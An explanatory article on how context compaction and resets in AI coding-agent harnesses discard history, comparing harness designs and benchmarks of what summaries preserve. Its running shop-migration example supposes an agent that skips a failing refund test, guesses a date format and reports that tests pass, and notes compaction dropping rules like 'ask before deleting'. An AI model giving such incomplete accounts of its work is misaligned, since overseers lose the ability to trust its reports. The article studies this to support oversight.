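# What context compaction and fresh context windows erase from an AI agent's record of its work

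## Where an agent's record of its work is kept

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file, running a command or editing code. On a short task, the model can read the whole history of the work at every step, but on a long task the history grows too large. The software around the model then replaces most of the history with a summary, or starts again with an empty history and some notes. People who leave agents to work for hours usually learn what happened from the report the agent writes at the end, when the model can no longer read most of the history. Other copies of the history often survive, and what anyone can later establish about the work depends on which copies exist and who can open them.

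### The loop and the window

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *context* is the sequence of tokens a model receives for one response, and the *context window* is the limit on how many it can read at once. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory. The limit covers the system prompt (instructions that the developer places before everything else), the tool definitions, every message, every tool result and the model's own output, including its reasoning. The newest Claude models have windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages.

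The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The *harness*, the software around the model, runs its tools, stores its messages and assembles the context for each call. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) trace this loop in *Context Compaction Theory* through a small job in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for a fix to a TypeError in main.py. The harness sends the model the request, along with the system prompt and the list of tools. The model asks to print the file, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the history. On the second call, the model locates the fault on line 42 and requests a patch. On the third, it requests a test run, and the long output pushes the history past the size at which the harness has to shrink it. How the harness does this determines whether the agent still has the user's request, the decision to patch or the test failures.

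Tool output fills most of an agent's context. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, had an agent compare eight review documents on organisms used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Within five calls the context reached 335,279 tokens, of which file contents made up 96.3%, the model's reasoning text 1.7% and the user's instructions 0.1%. Anyone can reopen the documents, but the choices, guesses and instructions that a later report has to get right are in the remaining few per cent. When the harness summarises the context to free up space, it removes them along with the file contents.

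A model with a 200,000-token window could not have finished that job without some measure of this kind, because the run passed 200,000 tokens on its fourth call and Anthropic's service rejects requests longer than the window. Larger windows postpone the problem, but a model's recall of details gets worse as the context grows, which practitioners call context rot.

### What happens at a boundary

*Compaction* replaces older history in the context with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. The model and prompt used to write the summary are the *compactor*, and in most agents the same model also does the work. Harnesses typically trigger compaction when the context fills 90–95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99%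 of the tokens and that two runs over the same material may keep different things. When Isabella He repeated the ageing task with compaction switched on, a summary of about 2,783 tokens replaced everything the agent had read and written up to that point.

In a *context reset*, the agent starts with an empty context and reads in only notes, files or version history. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), which documents a coding agent called Pi, presents compaction and a fresh start as the two options when the history outgrows the context window, and warns that a fresh start discards earlier decisions and unresolved work. A *boundary* is the point at which compaction or a reset happens.

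Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, give a compact notation for repeated compaction. They number the boundaries t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. P is the fixed prompt, meaning the system prompt and the task instruction, which the harness never compacts. H_t is the history that has built up since the previous boundary, and R_t is the most recent part of the exchange, which the harness keeps word for word. At boundary t the compactor writes a new summary, M_t, from the previous summary M_(t-1) and the history H_t, with P and R_t also in front of it. The first summary has no predecessor, so M_0 is empty. The agent then continues from

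P + M_t + R_t

where the plus sign means that one text follows another. After a context reset there is no M_t, and whatever notes and files the agent opens have to do its job.

In this scheme, nothing rereads H_1 after the first compaction. At the third boundary the compactor reads M_2 and H_3, so an event from the first stretch of work reaches M_3 only if both M_1 and M_2 contain it, or if the agent has come across traces of it again in the meantime. Tirmazi and colleagues note that each compaction runs on the output of an earlier one and can only discard more.

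A harness could avoid the chain by writing a new summary from the full stored history every time. The same paper calculates that, for a single query with Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens of history and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $13, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. Most deployed agents therefore carry the summary forward and leave the full history in storage, unused.

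### Four records and who can read them

Traces of the work now sit in four places.

| Record | What it holds | Who can read it | What a boundary does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live context | P, the latest summary, recent messages and everything since | The model; the user sees parts of it on screen | Removes the older history |
| Summary | The compactor's short version of that history | The model; the user only where the product shows it or stores it readably | Replaces it with a new one |
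| Workspace state | What the work has left outside the context: files, commits, database changes | Anyone with access, and the agent through its tools | Nothing |
| Stored transcript | The full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs | Whoever can open the storage; the model only if something fetches it | Nothing |

Even for a user who watches the whole session, memory is a poor substitute for the transcript, because the terminal shows less than the model receives. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent reads a file, the terminal shows one line, while the model receives 2,400 tokens of file contents. When it runs tests, the terminal shows a pass count but not the 1,200 tokens of output.

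Of these records, the summary varies most in whether users can read it. Claude Code displays a notice that it has compacted the conversation, but does the summarising off screen. Pi stores its summary as plain text in the session, where the user can open it. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them from, advises agents not to show the summary to the user when no unencrypted, displayable version exists. People who rely on such an agent's report cannot inspect the text it used to reconstruct its earlier work.

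The workspace can be inspected, and compaction does not change it, but it mostly shows where the work ended up. It contains the order of events, the alternatives considered and the reasons only if someone wrote them down there, and even version history covers only what the agent committed.

### Erased from view and erased altogether

Compaction removes earlier messages from the agent's context but does not itself delete them from storage. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, so the first hour of a session can still be on disk in full after several compactions. An agent with a file-reading tool and the right permissions could open this transcript, but the harness does not put the old history back into the context on its own. A new session also starts without the earlier conversation,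 which stays in storage.

Complete erasure has other causes, most of them settings. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. Users can change that period, stop the program from writing transcripts, or purge everything it has stored for a project. Separate terms apply to the copy on the company's servers. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists a standard retention period of 30 days for business customers and zero retention for some organisations. A user who deletes a session run on the web permanently removes its event data. So by the time someone asks about a job that finished six weeks ago, the only complete record may have been deleted, although nobody decided to delete it.

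Developers who build their own agents can lose the history sooner. OpenAI suggests that they may drop the items before the latest compaction item from their requests to keep them small. Unless the program has saved those items elsewhere, dropping them discards its transcript and leaves an encrypted summary in its place.

Work outside the context can also be lost, because an edit overwrites the earlier text. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before changing it, so the edit can be undone, but Anthropic states that these snapshots do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

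### One task, four things to account for

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a small shop's orders into a new database, and a few minutes later adds a rule: ask before deleting anything. A rule like this, which applies for the whole session, is a *standing instruction*. During the first hour, the refund test fails because it needs a payment service the agent cannot reach, so the agent runs the test suite without that test. The agent rewrites the code that reads dates, finds that the new version breaks another import, and restores the old file. It also reads 03/04/2026 in a supplier's file as 3 April without checking whether that supplier writes the month first. Two compactions later, the import finishes, and the agent reports that the orders are in the new database and the tests pass.

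The skipped test and the guess about dates are *deviations*, things the agent changed, skipped or assumed that its instructions did not call for. If the agent wrote a skip marker into the test file, the skipped test can be found in the workspace. But if the agent only left the test out of the command it ran, the source files look the same as they would after a full run. That command, which was part of H_1, is in the transcript but not in the live context. The current summary mentions it only if the compactor included it on two separate occasions.

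The abandoned fix leaves even less in the workspace, because the restored file is identical to the original. Outside the transcript, a line in the summary may be the only record of the attempt, and without it the agent, or a colleague who takes over, might try the same rewrite again.

In the date format example, the workspace contains every order imported from that supplier with its date read day-first, and the code that reads the dates that way, but neither marks the reading as a guess. The transcript does so only if the model wrote down its doubt at the time. If the model never stated the assumption, none of the four records identifies it as one, and someone would have to check the dates against the supplier's own description of the file to find the error.

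The user typed the standing instruction into the conversation, so its exact wording is in the transcript, but the workspace has no record of it. If the instruction had been part of P, the agent would still see it word for word. Instead, the agent now follows whatever version of it M_2 contains, if any. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way and recommends putting lasting rules in a project file, CLAUDE.md. That would put this instruction in the workspace too.

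The agent wrote its closing report from P, M_2, R_2, the work done since, and anything it chose to reopen. Its statement that "the tests pass" may match the latest test output exactly. But if M_2 omits the refund test, the context may contain no sign that a test is missing, and the agent can leave it out of the report without intending to conceal it. Asking the agent whether its summary is complete does not solve this, because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, errors in a summary cannot be detected from the compacted context alone. If the report does not mention refunds, a reader cannot tell whether the refund test passed or whether it never ran and that fact was lost at a boundary. The reader has to open the transcript or run the test to find out.

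## Finding out what the harness does when the context fills

How the harness compacts partly determines whether the skipped refund test or the guess about dates reaches the agent's closing report. Its developers choose when compaction starts, how much recent work is kept word for word, what instructions the compactor gets, and what the harness discards before the compactor runs. These choices differ between products and change between versions, but users can look most of them up.

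### One compaction in Pi

Pi's code is open, and Earendil describes each step of Pi's compaction. Suppose the shop's order migration runs in Pi on a model with a 200,000-token window.

Pi normally checks the size of the context at the end of each turn, when the agent has finished responding to a user message. Pi's *Compaction Reference* gives the condition for compacting:

contextTokens > contextWindow − reserveTokens

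The reserve leaves room for the model's response and is 16,384 tokens by default, so Pi compacts this job once the context passes 183,616 tokens, about 92% of the window. The user can also start a compaction by typing /compact. An agent that works for an hour on one task is still in the same turn, so it may fill the window before Pi checks the context size. If it does, the model provider rejects the next request as too large, and Pi compacts mid-turn.

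Pi next selects the part of the history to compress. According to Pi's *Compaction & Branch Summarization*, it starts at the newest message and works backwards, adding up estimated token counts until the total reaches 20,000. It keeps those messages, usually 5 to 20 turns, unchanged and sends everything older to the compactor. In the shop example, the older part is about 160,000 tokens and includes the user's original request and the rule about asking before deleting. Min and Chen's scheme puts the task instruction in the fixed prompt P, but Pi puts it in H_1, so after the first compaction the agent has only the summary's version of the request.

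Pi requests the summary separately from the conversation, using a system prompt for a summarisation assistant instead of the agent's prompt for a coding assistant. It passes the old messages as plain text so that the model does not continue the conversation, and specifies the summary's headings: Goal, Constraints & Preferences, Progress, Key Decisions, Next Steps and Critical Context. For later compactions, Pi uses a second prompt with instructions to merge the new material into the existing summary.

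Pi's code also uses the tool calls to keep a running list of the files the agent has read or changed, so the list does not depend on what the compactor includes. In the shop example, it should still name the file with the date code, which the agent rewrote and then restored, even though version control would show no change to it. The list would not show what the agent tried or why it gave up.

Finally, Pi builds the new context from the system prompt, the tool definitions, the summary and the recent turns, and adds the user's next message. Every request also includes the project's instruction file, AGENTS.md, so the agent still sees a rule written there even if the summary omits it.

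### How other harnesses differ

Anthropic and OpenAI document their own products. The figures below for Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI come from *Context Compaction Showdown* (2026), a comparison of seven coding agents. The comparison takes most of its details from another writer's analysis, so the figures are worth checking against the installed version. Min and Chen studied compaction in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

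| Harness | When it compacts | What it keeps word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 16,384 tokens below the window limit | System prompt, tool definitions, about 20,000 tokens of recent messages |
| Claude Code | Near the limit; the exact point depends on the model and settings | System prompt |
| Claude API, at a threshold | At 150,000 input tokens by default | System prompt; recent turns only if the developer puts them back |
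| Claude API, on demand | When the developer's program requests it | System prompt; recent turns if the developer chooses |
| OpenAI API | At a size the developer sets | Possibly some earlier items, which OpenAI does not specify |
| Codex CLI | At about 90% of the window, or earlier if the user sets a lower limit | With Codex models, whatever OpenAI's service returns |
| Gemini CLI | At about 50% of the window by default | The last 30% of the conversation |
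| OpenClaw | When the window is nearly full | A set number of messages from the start and end of the conversation |

Developers use the Claude API to build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that in threshold mode, the API drops every message before the summary. To keep the user's request word for word, a developer has to make the API pause after compacting and then put the request back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* instead recommends the on-demand mode, in which the developer's program substitutes the summary for the messages it covers and can leave the latest turns unchanged.

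Of these products, Claude Code has the most detailed published account of which instructions return after compaction. Anthropic states that Claude Code reloads from disk the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder, general rules and the agent's saved memory notes. Rules that apply only to certain files, and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, are absent until the agent opens a file they apply to. If the shop keeps a rule about invoices in its invoices folder, that rule may be missing from the context while the agent writes its report. Claude Code also restores any skills the agent has used, which are sets of instructions for particular kinds of task, but it cuts each one to 5,000 tokens and all of them together to 25,000, dropping the oldest first.

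According to Anthropic, Claude Code also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it returns only the path. These files help the agent continue its work, but they show only their current contents, so the date code would appear in its restored form, with no sign of the failed rewrite.

With either company's API, the developer's own program has to supply any instruction files. *Context Compaction Showdown* does not cover which instruction files Codex CLI and Gemini CLI reload after a compaction, but a user can test this by putting a code word in an instruction file, forcing a compaction without ever mentioning the word, and then asking the agent for the word without letting it open any files.

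Harnesses also differ in how they handle the previous summary. OpenClaw's prompt, which Min and Chen reproduce, tells the compactor to condense the old summary again along with the new messages, and to remove stale, duplicate or superseded details. The abandoned rewrite was superseded as soon as the agent restored the old file, so a compactor following this instruction may leave it out. The Claude API, as He describes it, summarizes earlier summaries in the same way as ordinary messages and tool results.

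OpenClaw is unusual in checking the summary. Its code makes the user's current task the first pending request and adds up to 12 missing identifiers, such as file paths, from the last ten messages it summarised. It then checks that all five required headings are present, that the identifiers are intact and that the task comes first. If the summary fails, OpenClaw requests a new one, and if that fails too, it cancels the compaction and leaves the history unchanged. These checks would catch a missing file path, but they would pass a summary that doesn't mention the skipped refund test.

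Gemini CLI reportedly makes a second model call to check the summary for omissions. That could catch the missing test, but *Context Compaction Showdown* doesn't measure how often the second call finds anything.

### What disappears without a summary

Harnesses also free space by deleting parts of the history. This can start long before the first compaction, and users may not be notified. *Context Compaction Showdown* reports that once the context passes a warning level, Claude Code removes redundant tool outputs on every turn without calling a model.

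Developers can turn on similar clearing in the Claude API. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the API by default keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces older ones with a placeholder when the input passes 100,000 tokens. The agent can still see each call it made and what it asked for, but not the result. This is considered one of the safest ways to recover space because the agent can call the tool again if it needs the data.

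That works for a file that nobody has changed since, but less well for evidence about a particular moment. Running the refund test again next week may give a different result or a different error. The contents of a file before an edit, or of a database table before a deletion, may be impossible to fetch again.

After clearing, the command that left out the refund test would still be in the context, because it is part of the tool call. If the optional setting clear_tool_inputs is on, the details of the calls are removed too, so the agent loses both the command that shows the test was skipped and the error that explains why. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, and the tool that runs the tests is an obvious one to exempt. The developer's program still holds the full history, and each API response includes the number of tool results the service cleared, so a program that saves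 these numbers has a record of when the agent lost access to its evidence.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and the Claude API returns this text in *thinking blocks*. A developer can also set the API to clear these blocks, and by default this setting keeps only the reasoning from the current turn. A new turn starts when the user sends an ordinary message, but not when a tool returns a result. So if a user types "carry on" after the first hour, the agent can no longer see any of its reasoning from that hour. If the developer doesn't turn this setting on, what the API keeps depends on the model, and for some models it keeps all earlier reasoning.

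In the shop example, the agent may have noted any doubt about the supplier's date format only in its reasoning. Once that reasoning is gone, the context still contains the command that imported the orders and perhaps its output, but no sign that the agent was unsure. Alternatives that the agent considered and rejected without trying may be lost in the same way.

Clearing also limits what a later summary can contain. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested both kinds of deletion in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The pruning method keeps the last exchange and the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output, and replaces older output with a placeholder if this frees at least 20,000 tokens. In the reasoning test, the harness deleted earlier thinking blocks just before summarisation, so the compactor worked only from the messages and tool calls, and a better prompt could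 not have recovered a reason that appeared only in the deleted text.

### What compactors have to write down

In October 2026, Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems. They counted a type of content as requested only if a sentence in the prompt asked for it. Eighteen prompts ask for decisions and 17 ask for remaining work. Nine of those 18, including Codex CLI's, do not ask for the reasons behind the decisions. Six prompts do not specifically request any of the survey's four types of content, which were facts, decisions, plans and the user's intentions.

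The survey had no category for failed attempts, skipped steps or assumptions. Three default prompts are available in full and can be checked for these items: OpenClaw's safeguard mode prompt, the Claude API's threshold compaction prompt, and the prompt in Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), a code library that can also compact an agent's history. Min and Chen left out the Claude API's prompt because they considered it unpublished, but Anthropic's documentation included it in May 2026.

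| Default prompt | Decisions | Remaining work | Failed attempts | Skipped steps | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, safeguard mode | Yes, without reasons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude API, threshold | No | Yes | Only as "learnings" | No | No |
| Anthropic SDK | Yes, with reasons | Yes | Yes, with reasons | No | No |

The SDK prompt is the only one that explicitly asks which approaches failed and why. It also asks for open questions, which might lead the compactor to include the ambiguous dates if the agent had treated them as unresolved, but the agent had settled on one reading. Pi's prompt also has no heading for skipped steps or assumptions. A compactor may record these without being told to, but it can follow every instruction in these prompts and still leave them out.

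This is probably because developers write these prompts to help an agent finish its task. The stated purpose of the summary in the Claude API's prompt is continuity. An agent can finish moving the orders without knowing that it left out a test, but the shop's owner needs to know that before relying on the refund code.

Developers can supply their own prompts, but in the Claude API, custom instructions replace the default prompt completely. Anthropic's example focuses on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so a developer who used it as written would lose the default instruction to record the current state and next steps. To add a line about skipped tests and keep the default instructions, a developer has to include the default prompt's text too.

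*Context Compaction Showdown* reports one test in which adding a seven-category checklist to the summary request lengthened the summary from 1,643 to 2,455 tokens. The categories included errors, test results and pending tasks, but not skipped steps or assumptions. The article calls the result a 49% improvement, though that figure measures length, and a longer summary can still omit the refund test.

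### Summaries that users cannot read

Finding out what the compactor kept requires reading the summary, because the prompt shows only what the compactor was told to write. A Pi user can open the summary after a compaction, notice that it omits the refund test, and correct the agent in the next message. The Claude API returns its summary to the developer's program, which can save a copy before the next compaction replaces it.

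Neither check is possible with OpenAI's encrypted item. OpenAI describes the item as carrying forward important state and reasoning, so it may preserve some of the agent's reasons. OpenAI's guide also explains how tools and settings carry over, but not what happens to a user's rules or to failed attempts.

The same harness may produce readable summaries with one model and encrypted ones with another. According to *Context Compaction Showdown*, Codex CLI calls OpenAI's encrypted service when it runs Codex models but writes an ordinary text summary with other models. Simon Zhou reverse-engineered the encrypted version and found that its prompts closely match those in the open-source code. The prompts give users some idea of what the compactor has to include, but users cannot check any particular summary. A February 2026 update recorded with OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* automatically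 turns on OpenAI's server-side compaction for agents that use its Responses API, so OpenClaw users can get encrypted summaries without choosing them.

Inspect, a framework for testing AI models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets developers choose whether it compacts an agent's history itself or leaves that to the model provider, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains. The Agent Client Protocol notes that some agents report only that a compaction has started and finished.

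If the user can't read the summary, they can still ask the agent about early events and compare its answers with the transcript. This works only while the transcript exists, and it tests only the events the user thinks to ask about.

### Questions to answer about any harness

The documentation, the code or a short session with a forced compaction should answer most of these:

- At what size does the harness compact, and does it clear tool results or reasoning before then?
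- Does the user's original request stay in the context word for word, and do rules that the user adds later?
- Which instruction files does the harness reload, and do any of them come back only when the agent opens a matching file?
- Does the compactor receive the old tool results and reasoning in full, or only what is left after clearing?
- Does the compaction prompt ask for failed attempts, skipped steps and assumptions? If the user adds such a request, does it supplement the default prompt or replace it?
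- At the next boundary, does the compactor add to the previous summary or write a new one from it?
- Can the user open the summary, and is that still true after switching to another model?
- Does the stored transcript mark each compaction and each clearing, so that a reader can work out what the agent could still see when it wrote its report?

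## Judging what a summary keeps and loses about the work

Compaction prompts rarely include instructions to record skipped steps or assumptions, but a prompt alone doesn't show what the summaries contain. Some researchers have compacted an agent's history and then asked the agent about its earlier work, while others have checked whether an agent can finish a job from the summary. The results suggest that summaries usually keep the gist of the goal and the next steps, but often lose exact details and the record of which files the agent touched. Hardly anyone has measured whether summaries keep failed attempts and skipped steps, which a person checking the agent's report needs to know about.

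### Asking an agent about its earlier work

In *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), the coding-agent company Factory compares its own compaction method with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on 36,611 messages from real software projects. Factory's method keeps one summary with fixed sections for the user's intent, file changes, decisions and next steps, and merges new material into it at each compaction. Anthropic's SDK writes a new structured summary each time, and OpenAI's service returns a compressed item that people can't read.

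At hundreds of points in these sessions, all three methods compacted the same history, and the agent then answered four types of question: recall (a specific fact, such as the original error message), artifact (which files the agent had changed and how), continuation (what to do next), and decision (what the agent had settled on for an earlier problem). GPT-5.2 graded each answer from 0 to 5 on six dimensions, without knowing which method had produced it.

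| Dimension | Factory | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of technical details | 4.04 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| Awareness of the current state | 4.01 | 3.56 | 3.64 |
| Knowledge of files touched | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| Completeness of the answer | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Ability to continue the work | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Following the question's format | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.92 |
| Overall, as published | 3.70 | 3.44 | 3.35 |

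All three methods scored lowest on knowledge of files, between 2.19 and 2.45. This dimension covers which files the agent created or changed, what it changed in them, and details such as function names and error messages. Even a summary with its own section for file changes scored only 2.45.

One session illustrates what the scores mean. A user reported that the address /api/auth/login returned a 401 error, the code for a failed login, even with a valid password. Over 178 messages and 89,000 tokens, the agent read the login code, found a misconfigured policy on requests from other websites, and traced the fault to an expired connection to Redis, the database that stored login sessions. It repaired the connection settings, added retries and ran the tests. Fourteen passed, and the agent then fixed the two that failed.

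After compaction, Factory asked the agent for the original error, including its code and address. Working from Factory's summary, the agent gave the code, the address and the cause, and scored 4.8. With Anthropic's summary, it recalled the 401 code and the link to session storage but not the address, and scored 3.9. With OpenAI's summary, it scored 3.2 because it recalled only that logins were failing and that some configuration needed fixing, which was true but too vague to help anyone find the error in a log.

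None of the three answers mentions the misconfigured policy on requests from other websites. The agent found that problem early, and the published list of its steps does not include a fix. Someone relying on the agent's report would want to know whether the problem is still there. The grading could not reveal this omission because the question was only about the original error.

Factory tested its own product and used a model to grade the results. It supports this method by citing research in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but it reports no human check of its own grades. The published overall scores also don't match Factory's description of them as the plain average of the six dimensions. Those averages are about 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72, which would reduce Factory's lead over OpenAI from 0.35 to about 0.24. These problems cast more doubt on the ranking than on the finding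 about files, since Factory had no reason to give its own product a low score.

It is less clear how bad a score of 2.45 is, because Factory gives no scores for an agent that still has its full history, and such an agent might also struggle to list every file. On the artifact questions, which ask directly about changed files, Factory's own method scored 3.6 and OpenAI's scored 2.8. The lower averages may therefore partly reflect answers to other questions, which didn't call for a list of files.

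### Finishing a job from a summary

A summary can be vague about the past and still be good enough to continue from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompAct-Bench* on 200 tasks: 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software bugs and 25 workspace tasks involving files and tools. They kept only tasks their agent had solved in all three attempts. For each task, they took one successful run, stopped it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had a model compact the history to 10% of its length in characters. The same agent then continued from the original instruction, the summary and the files at that point. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had taken.

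The researchers compared twelve models as compactors, and the same agent continued the work from each model's summaries. On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%, and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, at 46.0%. The type of task mattered more than the choice of compactor. Across all twelve compactors, the agent finished about 74% of the coding tasks, 43% of the searches and 32% of the workspace tasks.

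The success rate for searches fell at later boundaries, from 52.9% at the quarter mark to 42.6% at the halfway point and 34.6% at three-quarters. For coding, it rose from 64.0% to 72.7% and then 86.1%. The compactor had more history to compress at each later boundary in both tasks, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between search and coding to where the agent stores its progress. In a search, progress consists of the names the agent has considered, its reasons for ruling them out and the leads it has yet to follow. The web stores none of this, so the summary has to include it all. In coding, the agent writes its progress into the files. It had edited a file in 30% of the coding tasks by the quarter mark and in 88% by the three-quarter mark. It succeeded in 86.9% of the tasks with an edit before the boundary, against 53.0% of the others.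 Even an agent that received no summary finished more than half of the coding tasks from the partly edited files. Coding runs also had less left to do at the last boundary, after which 41% of the successful ones needed no more than two further actions.

In one coding task, the agent had diagnosed a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, and found an existing function that would help fix it. It had not yet changed any file, so this finding was recorded only in its history. Eight of the twelve summaries named the function, and four of those eight led to a fix. The four summaries that left it out all led to failure, because the agent spent about half of its eight remaining actions finding the function again. In the shop migration, the agent can still see the imported orders after any number of compactions, just as it could see edited files. But its reason for giving up on the date rewrite is only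 in the history, like the SymPy finding, so a summary that omits it loses it.

### What the summaries got wrong

Chen and colleagues measured what the summaries had lost by having GPT-5.6-Sol list what the agent needed to know at each boundary, about 28 items per task, and look for each item in the summary. *Retention*, the share of items that a summary still states, averaged 69.1%. The summaries omitted 25.3% of the items and distorted 5.6%. The paper gives these rates only for all items together, so they don't show whether facts survive better than, say, decisions.

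The model also checked the summaries used in failed runs for six types of error. In the table below, an "early failure" ended with a wrong or rejected result, and a run "out of actions" used up its allowance. The last column compares failed runs whose summary had the error with those whose summary did not.

| Error in the summary | Early failures with it | Runs out of actions with it | Largest increase in the agent's behaviour |
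|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission: an important fact or identifier is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% | Repeats finished work, +18.2 points |
| Factual distortion: a statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% | Repeats finished work, +7.4 points |
| Premature commitment: an open guess appears as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% | Acts on an unconfirmed guess, +5.2 points |
| Lost resolution: a settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% | Repeats finished work, +14.2 points |
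| Progress or state loss: finished or pending work is wrong | 55.2% | 44.6% | Repeats finished work, +13.8 points |
| Constraint or goal distortion: a target or limit has changed | 25.4% | 24.3% | Acts on an unconfirmed guess, +10.5 points |

An agent that has lost a fact usually looks for it, so omissions mostly slow it down. Distortions are more likely to mislead it. These findings are associations among failed runs, and harder tasks may produce both worse summaries and more repeated work. GPT-5.6-Sol, which assigned the labels, was also one of the twelve models that wrote summaries, although it did not see which model had written each one. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it.

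A larger problem for someone checking a report is that the list covers only what the agent needed to continue. A summary could keep every item on such a list and still not mention the skipped refund test.

### How much of the loss comes from the benchmark's design

CompAct-Bench probably overstates how often a single compaction makes an agent fail. It did not include a comparison in which the agent continued from the same points with its full history and the same limit on actions. Some of the 43.3% of runs that failed might have failed even without compaction, for example because the agent happened to take a slower route than in the original run.

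More than nine in ten failed runs ended when the agent reached its limit on actions. In one search the agent had only three actions left after the boundary, and some runs ended as they were reaching the right source. A user would normally let the agent continue, and would lose time but still get the answer. The limit does not explain every failure. In another search the agent had 140 actions left, and with eleven of the twelve summaries it gave a wrong answer after using only 29 to 70.

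The effect of the 10% target is harder to judge. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a record of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context, leaving about 27%. The three methods Factory tested kept only 0.7% to 1.4%.

A fixed percentage also makes summaries grow in proportion to the history, which compactors don't normally do. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* reports that the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015 as the input rose from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000. A 10% target is therefore strict for short histories and generous for long ones. At the first coding boundary in CompAct-Bench, the compactor had to fit about 2,300 tokens into 230, although harnesses normally wait until a history is many times longer before compacting it. The workspace tasks allowed summaries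 of several thousand tokens and still had the lowest success rate. The researchers tested whether compactors could hit other length targets, but not how well the agent performed with those summaries.

Satish and colleagues measured the effect of compaction by running an agent on 100 software bugs with and without it, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that anyone can download. Summaries that aimed to halve the history lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. Clearing old tool results, which leaves the other messages in place, made almost no difference. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, had Claude Code build the same software feature in twelve runs, with no full-history runs for comparison. The harness compacted the history at least once in every run, and all twelve passed their tests.

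The benchmark may understate the loss because it tests only one compaction boundary. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 4,265 sessions with Claude and Codex coding agents and found at least one compaction in 9.7% of them. The sessions with compactions averaged 3.7 each.

The success rates in CompAct-Bench are more useful for comparing compactors than for predicting how often a particular product will fail. They also don't measure whether an agent's report would be complete, since an agent can pass every test and still have forgotten what it tried.

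### The goal and the current state

CompAct-Bench kept the user's instruction word for word, so it could not test whether a summary preserves the goal. Some harnesses also keep the user's messages. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that Mistral Vibe restores the user's earlier messages after compaction. Other harnesses rely on the summary to preserve the goal. In the login session, even the vaguest answer included the fact that logins were failing, which suggests that the gist of a goal survives better than its details.

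The shop's agent will probably still know that it is moving orders to a new database. It is more likely to lose the rule about asking before deleting. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports that, in a test on agents' instruction files, one compaction kept 83% of procedures but only 53% of safety rules.

Summaries usually describe the current state well enough for an agent to continue, but they can be wrong about what is finished or still available. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) compares what an agent does next with and without compaction at 590 boundaries. In one example, the agent was collecting payment requests page by page. The summary described variables that held the earlier results, but those variables no longer existed. In all five runs from the summary, the agent asked for page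 2, and in four it then hit an error and fetched the first page again. The researchers chose this example for clarity, and its effect was about five times the average. The agent discovers this kind of error as soon as it tries to use the missing variables, but it may never run into a mistake about past work.

### Exact details, files and test results

Names, numbers and file paths are easy to test because an answer is either right or wrong. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked Claude about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and said the other 60% were lost. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent that repeatedly summarised its memory lost about half of twelve facts spread through a long document, while an agent that could retrieve the original text kept about 95%.

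These losses are avoidable. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) describes a compaction system that automatically checks for critical strings. Across 134 compactions, the summaries kept every critical string and contained no invented ones. The system also compressed much less, removing 54% of the conversation on average. It can protect only strings the check treats as critical, and a detail's importance may not be obvious at the time.

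In one CompAct-Bench search, the agent had to find the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked. The answer, Seeker 1, had already appeared twice in its search results among pages of spam. Nine of the twelve summaries left the name out, and the other three treated it as part of the spam. The agent never searched for the name in any of the runs that followed, and all of them failed.

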